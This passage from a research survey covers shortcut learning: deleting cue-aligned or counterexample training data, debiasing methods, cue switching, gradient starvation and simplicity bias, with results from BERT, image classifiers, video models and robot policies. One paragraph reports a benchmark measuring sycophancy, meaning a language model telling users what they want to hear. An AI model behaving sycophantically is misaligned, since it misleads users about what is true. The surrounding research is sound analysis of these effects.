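Reif and Schwartz deleted about 83,000 MNLI pairs, so we can't tell from their HANS result which of those pairs mattered. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, deleted only counterexamples to word overlap. They ranked the neutral and contradiction pairs in MNLI by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, then deleted more and more pairs, starting with those with the highest share.

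Deleting more counterexamples steadily lowered accuracy on HANS, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. With all the training data, BERT-base scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. With 6.4% of the data deleted, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, about the same as a BERT with no pretraining. RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher. Deleting counterexamples also raised the share of entailed pairs in the training data from 33% to about 36%. The random control doesn't reproduce this change, but it seems too small to explain the result.

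The 727 pairs at the top of the list are those in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently. About 85% of the 727 resemble the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, where the words can appear in any order. BERT-base also does best on lexical overlap pairs, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on constituent pairs and 52.7% on subsequence pairs. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from a small number of counterexamples, but doesn't enable it to handle patterns absent from the fine-tuning data.

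Learning from counterexamples takes longer. During fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on all MNLI development pairs stopped rising after about five epochs, but its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers who stop training when overall accuracy levels off may therefore conclude that a model can't stop relying on the cue when it just hasn't been trained for long enough.

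A few hundred counterexamples aren't always enough. The Quora data contain 247 pairs with exactly the same words but different meanings, yet BERT-base scored only 36.1% on the version of PAWS made from Quora questions. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each challenge set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but needed nearly 12,000 examples to reach around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and have more complex grammar, while those in HANS come from a small set of templates.

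### Restoring counterexamples, or debiasing without them

Reif and Schwartz also put some of the deleted examples back, using the clustering split. Restoring 20% of them (about 16,600 pairs for MNLI) closed about half of the gap between the model trained without counterexamples and the one trained on all the data. Further examples helped less, and even with 70% restored, RoBERTa-large still performed worse than the model trained on everything.

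They then tried two remedies that use only the remaining cue-aligned examples. The first was *self-debiasing*, a method by Utama and colleagues in which the bias-only model is a briefly trained version of the main model. For MNLI, the bias-only model was trained on 2,000 examples for three epochs, and its predictions were used to reweight the examples. The second used dataset cartography to keep only the most ambiguous third of the examples.

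| Accuracy on counterexamples (%) | MNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples deleted, ordinary training | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| Counterexamples deleted, self-debiasing | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| Counterexamples deleted, most ambiguous third kept | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| All training data, ordinary training | 71.9 | 73.5 |

Neither remedy gained as much as two points, and the gains are probably noise, since scores varied by up to 1.9 points between runs. Both remedies only change how much each training example counts. On the original data, they can give more weight to the counterexamples, but here the ones the clustering had identified had all been deleted. Reif and Schwartz tried only these two remedies, on one kind of split. But there is a general reason to expect any method that only reweights or filters the training data to fail when the cue is always right.

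### Why the training loss can't identify the intended feature

Suppose one model uses only the cue and another only the intended feature, and both predict the correct label with the same confidence on every training example. For any loss function L and any weights w_i on the examples,

$$\sum_i w_i\,L\bigl(f_{\text{cue}}(x_i),y_i\bigr)=\sum_i w_i\,L\bigl(f_{\text{intended}}(x_i),y_i\bigr).$$

Deleting an example sets its weight to zero, so deletion can't distinguish between the two models either. A validation set drawn from the same distribution also can't distinguish between them.

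Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe this in terms of the set of all models f in a class 𝓕 whose expected loss on the training distribution p is at most ε:

$$\mathcal F^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\mathcal L_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

When ε is small, the models in this set make nearly the same predictions on data like the training data but can differ a lot on other data. If the cue is always right, the set includes a model that uses only the cue, even at ε = 0.

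Without counterexamples, something other than the training loss determines which model results, and that model often relies on the cue. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, study the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest predictive features and ignore more complex ones that predict equally well. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. Each of their training images is a collage of four small pictures (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object), any one of which reveals the label. They trained 32 small networks per experiment and repeated each experiment five times. With ordinary training or popular regularisers, every network used only the handwritten digit and scored no better than chance when one of the other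 pictures was the only clue.

Deleting counterexamples can do more harm when some labels are wrong. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and researchers keep only the examples in which the cue agrees with the recorded label. The cue then fits all the remaining examples, while the intended feature doesn't fit the mislabeled ones. A model can therefore reach a lower training loss by using the cue than by using the intended feature, whereas the two would fit equally well if every label were correct.

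In the extreme case, a cheating rate of 1, the label words that He and colleagues planted were always correct, and every model did no better than guessing. Ordinary training had taught the model the planted word instead of the intended feature. The model trained with product of experts had learned neither, because the bias-only model predicted every label correctly and left a zero gradient on every example. He and colleagues conclude that more information is needed, such as additional or altered examples.

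RoBERTa did better than this on MNLI because the cues there are less exact. Clusters only approximate them, and a pair with its cluster's usual label may contradict some other cue. Pretraining may also make the intended feature easier to learn. The test therefore measures mainly which features a model tends to learn when more than one fits the training data. That is useful to know, but the test is unfair to debiasing methods that work by giving more weight to counterexamples. The results may differ for models that learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, which Reif and Schwartz did not test.

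### Where the missing information can come from

Some methods train several models that fit the same data in different ways and use outside information to choose between them. Teney and colleagues train a collection of small classifiers on a shared feature extractor. For any two of them, they penalise the similarity

$$\delta(h)=\nabla_h\,g_1(h)\cdot\nabla_h\,g_2(h),$$

where h is the internal representation of a training example and g is the score of the label that the classifier ranks highest. The gradient shows which parts of h would change that score. All the classifiers have to fit the training labels, but the penalty pushes them to depend on different features, so their predictions diverge on less familiar inputs. In the collages, this let them learn patterns that ordinary training had ignored.

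The training data still don't show which classifier uses the intended feature. Teney and colleagues suggest choosing it with a small OOD validation set, with counterfactual examples, or by having an expert inspect what each classifier has learned. Their best reported accuracy assumes a perfect choice, so it only measures whether the collection contains a good classifier, not whether anyone could find it in practice.

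DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, also needs unlabeled data in which the cue and the intended feature no longer always agree. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Each head learns the training labels, while an added penalty makes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled data as close to statistically independent as possible:

$$L_{\text{MI}}=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\bigr).$$

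The penalty is the mutual information of the two heads' predictions, which is zero when knowing one prediction reveals nothing about the other. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because in a two-label task a head could always give the opposite of the other head's answer while relying on the same feature. Another penalty can stop a head from giving nearly all the unlabeled examples the same label. The method then requires true labels for the few examples on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

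Lee and colleagues deleted all counterexamples from the Waterbirds training data, leaving only water birds on water and land birds on land. DivDis, with two heads and 16 extra labels for choosing between them, reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. Two independently trained networks reached 36.0% when the better one was chosen in the same way, so the extra labels helped little without the diverse heads. Even with four labels, DivDis beat two methods that trained on 128 labeled examples from the shifted data. A version of Teney and colleagues' method scored 33.4%, but it used two models instead of their 32.

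On images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph, one extra label was enough to choose the right head. A person could also choose it without new labels by using a technique that highlights the part of an image each head relies on. Either way, most of the information comes from the unlabeled images, which include cases where the two features predict different labels. Such images may be harder to collect when nobody knows what the cue is. DivDis is also not the best choice when counterexamples are available. On the original CelebA data, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice.

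A teacher model can also supply the missing information, as in the medical-imaging study, where the teacher was trained only on a small curated dataset. The quality of that dataset then limits the teacher, and someone still has to assemble it without the cue.

Adding data from related tasks may not help on its own. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on the Quora pairs together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, nearly a million additional examples. This raised its accuracy on the Quora version of PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they deleted 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, accuracy fell to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%. Accuracy on ordinary Quora data was 91.3% every time.

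## Is the intended feature learned once the cue is gone?

Researchers who delete or discount cue-aligned examples hope the model will learn the intended feature instead. But it might find another cue, or learn nothing useful because the task is too hard. Ravichander and colleagues designed their artificial datasets to distinguish these outcomes in BERT. Researchers have since found some of the same problems in image classifiers, video models and robots, but few studies have tested deletion on large pretrained models.

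### Six tasks with planted cues

Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences, so BERT's pretraining on English has little influence. In the *greater number* task, BERT decides whether the first sequence starts with the larger number. In the *sum* task, it decides whether the first five numbers of the first sequence add up to more than the first five of the second. The *factorisation* task is the one mentioned earlier about multiples of 7, 11 and 13.

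The other three tasks use English sentence pairs with two labels, entailment and non-entailment:

- *Lexical inference*: the sentences differ in one word, such as *sickness* and *illness*, and BERT decides whether the two words are synonyms or antonyms.
- *Logical inference*: the premise lists people who are walking down the street, and the hypothesis joins some names with "and" and "or".
- *Common-sense inference*: the hypothesis replaces a pronoun in the premise with one of the two people it could refer to.

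Each dataset contains two cues, and the debiasing method is given information about only one, the *targeted cue*. This cue is a single word or number. In lexical inference, the sentences normally begin "What the group hate most is", but *like* in place of *hate* points to entailment and *love* points to non-entailment. The second cue is whether the two sentences start with the same extra phrase ("What we think" or "What we believe"). The phrases are the same if the label is entailment and different if it isn't.

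Ravichander and colleagues measure reliance on a cue by how often the model's predictions agree with it. If w₁ is the targeted cue, w₂ the second cue, t the intended feature and ŷ the prediction, then

$$p(\hat y\mid w_1)=\sum_{t}\sum_{w_2}p(\hat y\mid w_1,w_2,t)\,p(w_2)\,p(t).$$

This measurement requires the cues to be independent of each other and of the intended feature. Otherwise, a model that used only the second cue would also seem to follow the targeted cue. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, 1 means the model always follows it, and a value below 0.5 means the model tends to predict the opposite of what the cue indicates.

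### How debiasing shifts reliance to the second cue

The table shows reliance on each cue, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Targeted cue: ordinary | Targeted cue: product of experts | Second cue: ordinary | Second cue: reweighting | Second cue: product of experts | Second cue: confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.986 | 0.502 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
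| Sum | 0.978 | 0.499 | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorisation | 0.979 | 0.502 | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 0.902 | 0.495 | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.847 | 0.495 | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Common-sense inference | 0.924 | 0.477 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

In lexical inference, product of experts reduced reliance on the targeted cue from 0.902 to 0.495, seemingly eliminating that reliance. It also increased reliance on the second cue from 0.750 to 1.000, so BERT's predictions always matched that cue. On pairs with neither cue, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.1%. BERT had therefore learned something about synonyms but did not use it when the second cue was present.

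That 2.5-point gain was the largest in the experiment. On the other five tasks, no debiasing method raised accuracy on cue-free pairs by more than a point, and product of experts lowered it by six points on logical inference.

The gradients may explain the switch. In ordinary training, the targeted cue is enough to fit the examples that contain it, so the second cue can't reduce the loss on them much. Product of experts nearly removes those examples from training. BERT then has to reduce its loss on the rest, where the second cue is the easiest predictor. How far it switches depends on what else it can learn. On the greater-number task, which is easy, its reliance on the second cue rose only slightly. BERT couldn't learn factorisation or common-sense inference at all, and on those tasks it almost always followed the second cue.

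Reweighting and product of experts consistently increased reliance on the second cue. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing in general does this, but confidence regularisation lowered that reliance in three of the six tasks. Confidence regularisation also removed less of the targeted cue, leaving a reliance of 0.683 in common-sense inference. Because its targets train the model to be unsure about cue-aligned examples, the model gains less from learning another way to predict them.

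The methods may not be to blame for the switch. If researchers deleted every example with the targeted cue and trained BERT normally on the rest, the second cue would remain, and nothing in the training would stop BERT from learning it. A debiased model that switches may therefore match its clean-trained reference very well, because the reference's training data is free only of the cue researchers knew about.

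### When there is no other cue to switch to

Ravichander and colleagues then left out the second cue, so debiasing removed the only planted shortcut. They also estimated each task's difficulty by its *description length*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs.

In the online version of this measure, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Sender and receiver train the same model on the blocks sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and a pure guess between two labels costs 1 bit. With S blocks B₁ to B_S, n₁ examples in the first block, and a model θ_j trained on the first j blocks, the total is

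$$L=n_1-\sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i\in B_{j+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A task that the model learns quickly has a short description, while one that it can't learn needs about one bit per example, the same as sending the labels without a model.

| Task | Description length (bits) | Ordinary training (%) | Reweighting (%) | Product of experts (%) | Confidence regularisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
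| Greater number | 3,877 | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Sum | 7,180 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorisation | 16,426 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 461 | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 477 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Common-sense inference | 480 | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

(Accuracy is on test pairs without the cue.)

Removing the cue clearly succeeded only on the greater-number task, where BERT learned to compare the numbers better. Reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the sum task, which has nearly twice the description length, every method lowered accuracy. BERT stayed near chance on factorisation and common-sense inference.

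The test sets for the number tasks have about 16,400 pairs each. Factorisation has a description length of 16,426 bits, or about one bit per pair, so BERT's predictions saved no bits. The greater-number task needs less than a quarter of a bit per pair.

The measure is much less informative for the English tasks. Ravichander and colleagues computed it on only 476 pairs per task, and all three results are close to 476 bits, even for logical inference, which BERT learns almost perfectly from its 20,000 training examples. With so few pairs, the measure can't show whether BERT is unable to learn a task or just needs more data.

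### When deletion works better than reweighting

Ravichander and colleagues also compared deletion with the three debiasing methods on lexical inference, with both cues present and each agreeing with the label 90% of the time. Deletion removed the targeted cue from the training data entirely. As mentioned earlier, deletion suffered most as the cue became more common. The researchers also varied two other conditions:

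- *Amount of data*: reweighting and product of experts became better at ignoring the targeted cue as the training set grew from 1/64 of its full size. Deletion didn't need more data for this, since a model can't learn a cue it never sees.
- *Wrong labels*: as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 50%, ordinary training and confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted cue. The other methods relied more on the second cue, and deletion most of all.

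The results for wrong labels make sense if the planted cues still matched the recorded labels. Wrong labels weaken the connection between a sentence's meaning and its label, so a cue that still matches the label becomes relatively more useful. After deletion removes the targeted cue, the second cue is the only planted cue left to predict the labels.

Deletion therefore seems best suited to a rare cue that researchers can identify exactly, in data with few wrong labels and no other strong cue. For word overlap, MNLI meets the first requirement but probably not the others. Confidence regularisation did worse than the other methods in many of the conditions, and sometimes did hardly better than ordinary training.

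These experiments are simpler than real debiasing because the researchers planted the cues themselves, used at most two, and gave the methods exact information about the targeted one. They checked the switch to the second cue with DeBERTa-large, but only on the English tasks. They report that it behaved much like BERT, but the check is hard to interpret because the published figure is labeled with one cue in its caption and the other on its axes.

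### The same problem in images

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested for the same switch in image classifiers and named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The model must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images and both mislead in 0.25%.

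The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on data like the training data, then the change in accuracy when one or both cues mislead. *Group subsampling* is the balancing method that Idrissi and colleagues tested. Here it uses labels for one cue or both.

| Training | ID accuracy (%) | Background misleads (points) | Object misleads (points) | Both mislead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
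| Group subsampling by background | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group subsampling by object | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group subsampling by both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the backgrounds made the background harmless but more than tripled the loss from a misleading object. Balancing the objects raised the loss from a misleading background to 60.2 points, nearly four times the usual loss.

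Group subsampling by background keeps only 10% of the images. The object still matches the car in 95% of those, and the classifier can no longer use the background as well. Part of the larger loss from a misleading object could also come from training on so few images, which can't be ruled out without a random subset of the same size. However, group DRO, which keeps all the images, also raised that loss, to 26.9 points, when it had only background labels.

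Balancing both cues avoids the switch but leaves about 1% of the images, and accuracy on familiar data falls to 71.1%. If k independent cues each match the label 95% of the time, balancing them all leaves 0.1ᵏ of the data. With three such cues, that would leave a thousand images out of a million.

Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure for these methods, would show a major improvement here and hide a large drop in another group. Balancing the backgrounds raises accuracy from about 28% to 57% on images where both cues mislead, but lowers it from about 86% to 56% on images where only the object misleads, which are 19 times as common in the training data. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate figure for each cue.

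Methods that infer the cue from an early stage of training don't reliably solve the problem either. After one epoch, an ordinarily trained network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice uses such a network to decide which examples to emphasise. When that network was trained for one epoch, the method reduced the loss from a misleading background to 8.1 points but increased the loss from a misleading object to 13.3. When it was trained for two epochs, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively.

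Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, does well on both cues. It trains several output layers, each on images in which the researchers have altered one of the cues, and another classifier sets the weight of each layer. The researchers have to know what kinds of cue to alter. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that a model made invariant to a complete set of such edits would depend only on the intended feature. But the set is never complete in practice, and the automatic checkers sometimes approve edits that change the label.

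### Filtering the data for newer models

The closest recent equivalent of deletion comes from research on models that answer questions about videos. Many of these questions can be answered from the text alone. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 58.2% of the questions in the VideoMME benchmark right without seeing the video, compared with 25% for guessing.

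They gave GPT-5-mini the 263,071 questions of a training set for video and image models, without the videos or images, and deleted every question it answered correctly. This left 181,710 questions, or 69.1%. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these with reinforcement learning. Compared with training on the full set, deletion improved performance by up to 6.2 points. ("Up to" means that this is the best case.)

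The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and rewards the correct answers. If r_i is the reward for answer i, the model learns from the *advantage*

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

In GRPO, if all the answers to a question are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. GRPO thus already gives less weight to the easiest questions, much as product of experts gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model has solved. Questions that the model sometimes guesses correctly are more of a problem. Suppose two out of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, whether the model used the video or guessed from the wording. Deleting such questions removes the reward for guessing.

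Deletion could also reverse the cue. GPT-5-mini's answer is wrong for every question left in the training set, so a model could learn to avoid the option that seems most plausible from the text. On a question with four options, this alone would raise the accuracy of guessing from 25% to 33%. The results suggest that this wasn't a major factor. Using 16 frames per video, Zhang and colleagues found that training raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on all questions in three benchmarks and by 2.3 points on those that require the video. Avoiding plausible options would have lowered accuracy on the questions that can be answered from text, so the overall gain would have been much smaller.

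*UniVLR* (2026) reports a similar benefit from filtering. Adding about 40,000 unfiltered visual reasoning examples to the training data lowered accuracy, while adding 21,500 filtered ones helped. The filter removed questions that a model could already answer without the intermediate visual steps, but it also removed examples with faulty reasoning or images of unsuitable proportions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from removing shortcuts.

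The danger of leaving cue-aligned questions in the training data is clearest for a smaller model. In *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated videos of colliding objects, with questions about what would happen if one object were removed. In 74% of the training questions, removing the object made no difference, so a model could answer by describing the original video. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with GRPO lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 63.1% on cases that require real inference.

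Wu and colleagues trained a bias-only model on the easy questions, rather than deleting them, and rewarded the main model for differing from it. Accuracy on the counterfactual questions rose to 79.1%, compared with 64.9% for GRPO. But when they pulled the main model *towards* the bias-only model, it still reached 74.3%, so about two thirds of the gain can't be due to avoiding the shortcut. The 79.1% also covers questions of both kinds, so we can't tell from it how much of the lost inference came back. A deletion baseline would have been easy to add, since the training set has 4,799 questions that require inference, almost five times as many as they used.

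In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a cue from 10% to 90% in mathematics, instruction following and question answering. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers. The language models often did worse when the cue was stronger, but not always, and no training method was best in every case.

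Newer models also seem not to generalise from one cue to others. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concludes that this training makes Gemma and Llama models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow. One version of the method left Llama almost unchanged on cues held out of training.

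Instructions in the prompt can backfire too. *Beacon* (2025) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors occurred when the user's message was emotional. Telling the model to disregard emotion lowered its accuracy from 88.0% to 78.7%, and errors caused by the tone of an answer appeared for the first time. The emotion-related errors that the instruction targeted also roughly doubled, from 7.5% of answers to 14.7%, so the model did not simply replace one cue with another.

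### Robots that follow the camera

A robot policy can still rely on a cue after pretraining on a very large dataset. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. They used two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. When they gave π0 one set's instruction with the other set's camera position, it often carried out the task it had learned from that position. It succeeded in only 20% of trials.

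Every demonstration was cue-aligned, so Xing and colleagues added data rather than deleting any. The new demonstrations used a third object, filmed from both camera positions. They show that the same instruction can occur with either position, although they contain no direct counterexamples for the original two instructions. Success rose to 75%, and π0 stopped relying on camera position. Generating artificial views of the original demonstrations from the other position raised success to 55%. These real-world experiments are small, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge.

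They explain the problem with *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose a dataset combines two equally large parts with no instructions or camera positions in common. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mutual information between instruction and position is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where C is the sum of the entropies (a measure of variety, in bits) of the instructions and positions within each part. If each part has one instruction and one position, C is 0 and the result is 1. With five equally common instructions in each part, it falls to 0.46. However, the camera position still reveals exactly which part an example belongs to, so the cue hasn't gone away. There is just more that it leaves undetermined.

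More varied training data can make a model less successful if the variation is tied to the task. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own position, a smaller model's success fell to zero.

Other simulations gradually weakened the connection between camera position and task. The models stopped relying on this connection before they could do the task from unfamiliar camera positions. So a model can stop using a cue well before it learns the intended feature.

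### Cues that come from pretraining

Deleting a cue from the fine-tuning data stops a model from learning the cue there. It doesn't necessarily remove a cue that the model learned earlier. A simple classifier shows why. Suppose its score for entailment includes a term wx, where x is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise. If p is the predicted probability of entailment and y is 1 for entailed pairs and 0 for others, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to w is

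$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,x.$$

If researchers delete every example with the cue, x is always 0, so the gradient for the weight w is also 0 and w keeps the value it had before fine-tuning. If that value is 2 and the rest of the input favours neither label, the classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.88 whenever the cue is present, however long it trains on cue-free data.

Unlike removing the cue, rebalancing trains w directly. If half the examples with the cue are entailed, the average gradient on such neutral inputs is 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, so training lowers w. Training a neural network on cue-free data can also change its response to a cue, but only as a side effect, because the same weights handle many features.

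*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models, treating the correlations they inherit from pretraining as a hidden common cause of input and answer. There is good evidence that pretrained models contain such cues:

- Many ImageNet training photographs of cardboard boxes have a Chinese watermark. When Li and colleagues added a similar one to the test photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50 across all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. CLIP, which learns from images and captions on the web, had no ImageNet training in this test, yet the watermark raised its accuracy on boxes by 12 to 16 points. One of its pretraining datasets contains watermarked boxes too. (ImageNet has 50 test images of boxes, so 12 points is six images.)
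- Llama-70B tends to infer drug use from mentions of alcohol in medical notes without any training on the task. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports such errors in 66.2% of the relevant cases, and in 33.8% when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- Three robot policies pretrained on the same large collection of datasets picked up a can of cola when Xing and colleagues told them to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different datasets.

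Better prompts only sometimes help. *SpurLens* (2025) tried five prompting strategies, including one that explicitly listed misleading background features, on models that process images and text. None of the strategies removed the models' reliance on such features.

A cue is easier to remove if the model learned it only in fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) added a marker to every negative film review and no positive ones, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the reviews. Its accuracy on balanced test data fell from about 87% before fine-tuning to about 51% after. The model already had the intended feature, but fine-tuning had taught it to use the marker instead.

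They then shrank the change that fine-tuning had made to the model's weights. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between its values after and before fine-tuning,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}},$$

split this difference into components ordered by size, and kept only the largest. As they kept fewer components, accuracy rose towards 87% and the effect of the marker disappeared. On MNLI and three other datasets with natural cues, Sun and Troitskii reduced the gap between groups that align with the cue and groups that don't by 23% to 68%, while losing less than two points of accuracy. They can't say how much of this came from removing the cue selectively and how much from moving the whole model back towards its original state.

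The method can't help with a cue learned in pretraining, because the cue is already in the base weights. None of these studies directly tests whether deleting the cue from the fine-tuning data can help. A direct test would start with a model known to follow a cue, fine-tune one copy on data with the cue deleted and another on data with the cue balanced, and compare how much the two copies and the original rely on it. If the model behaves like the simple classifier, deletion should leave most of the reliance in place and balancing should reduce it.

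## What do deletions show about the order of learning?

A neural network usually learns an easy cue early in training. After that, it learns little else from the examples it can solve with that cue, which may explain why deleting some examples can change what a network learns from the others. The evidence comes mostly from BERT, ResNet image classifiers and smaller networks, and the work from 2026 still uses such models.

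### How a cue starves the intended feature

With two labels, the logistic loss on an example depends only on its *margin* m, the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The loss and the size of its gradient are

$$L(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, the model can't distinguish the labels, so the margin is about 0 and the gradient is 0.5. Suppose the model then learns a cue that gives an example a margin of 4. The probability of the correct label rises to 98.2%, and the gradient falls to about 0.018, roughly 1/28 of its starting value. The intended feature predicts the label as well as before, but the model now learns very little about it from this example. On a counterexample, the same cue gives a margin of −4 and a gradient of 0.982, so one counterexample has as much influence as about 55 cue-aligned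 examples.

The overall effect depends on how often the cue is right. Suppose it points to the correct label in a share q of the examples, while the intended feature always does. If the model first finds the best weight for the cue alone, the cue gives a margin of log(q/(1−q)) on cue-aligned examples and the negative of that on counterexamples. The gradient is then 1−q on each cue-aligned example and q on each counterexample. The average gradient towards using the intended feature is

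$$g=q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

| Training data | Share of examples where the cue is right | Average gradient towards the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cue balanced | 50% | 0.50 |
| Cue usually right | 90% | 0.18 |
| Most counterexamples deleted | 99% | 0.02 |
| All counterexamples deleted | 100% | approaches 0 |
| All cue-aligned examples deleted | 0% | approaches 0 |

Half of this gradient comes from the counterexamples, however rare they are. The last row shows that deleting every cue-aligned example slows learning of the intended feature as much as deleting every counterexample, because the reversed cue then fits all the remaining data. This slowdown may have added to the damage that blunt deletion did on SNLI and MNLI.

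A model still learns as its gradient approaches zero, but the learning can be too slow to matter. If a linear model has a cue that is always right and whose values are three times as large as those of the intended feature, the cue's contribution to the margin grows nine times as fast. This is because the cue's size scales both the updates to its weight and the weight's effect on the score. When the margin reaches 4, the cue contributes 3.6 and the intended feature 0.4. For the intended feature to contribute 4, the total margin would have to reach 40. With very small training steps, the intended feature takes about 400 trillion times as long to contribute 4 as it would if the researchers had deleted the cue.

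*Gradient starvation* is the name for this effect. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a more general definition. If s_i is the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* is the trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

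$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0.$$

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with two labels, making the stronger of two features even stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weaker one. The proof requires the two features to overlap in the training examples. If each feature had its own examples, the network could learn both without interference.

### What networks ignore when a simpler feature is present

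*Simplicity bias* is the preference for simple features that Teney and colleagues studied with collages. Gradient starvation is one mechanism that could produce it. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested simplicity bias on artificial data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. On the first feature, a single threshold separated the labels. On each of the other 49, the labels alternated in five bands, so a model needed four thresholds to separate them.

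To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values from randomly chosen examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they did this to the simple feature, but doing it to all 49 complex features at once had no effect on the networks' predictions and almost none on their confidence. When they removed the simple feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex features, so the data and the networks had been adequate for learning them.

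The result was similar with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones predict better. In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, could predict them all. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, although they scored 100% when trained without it.

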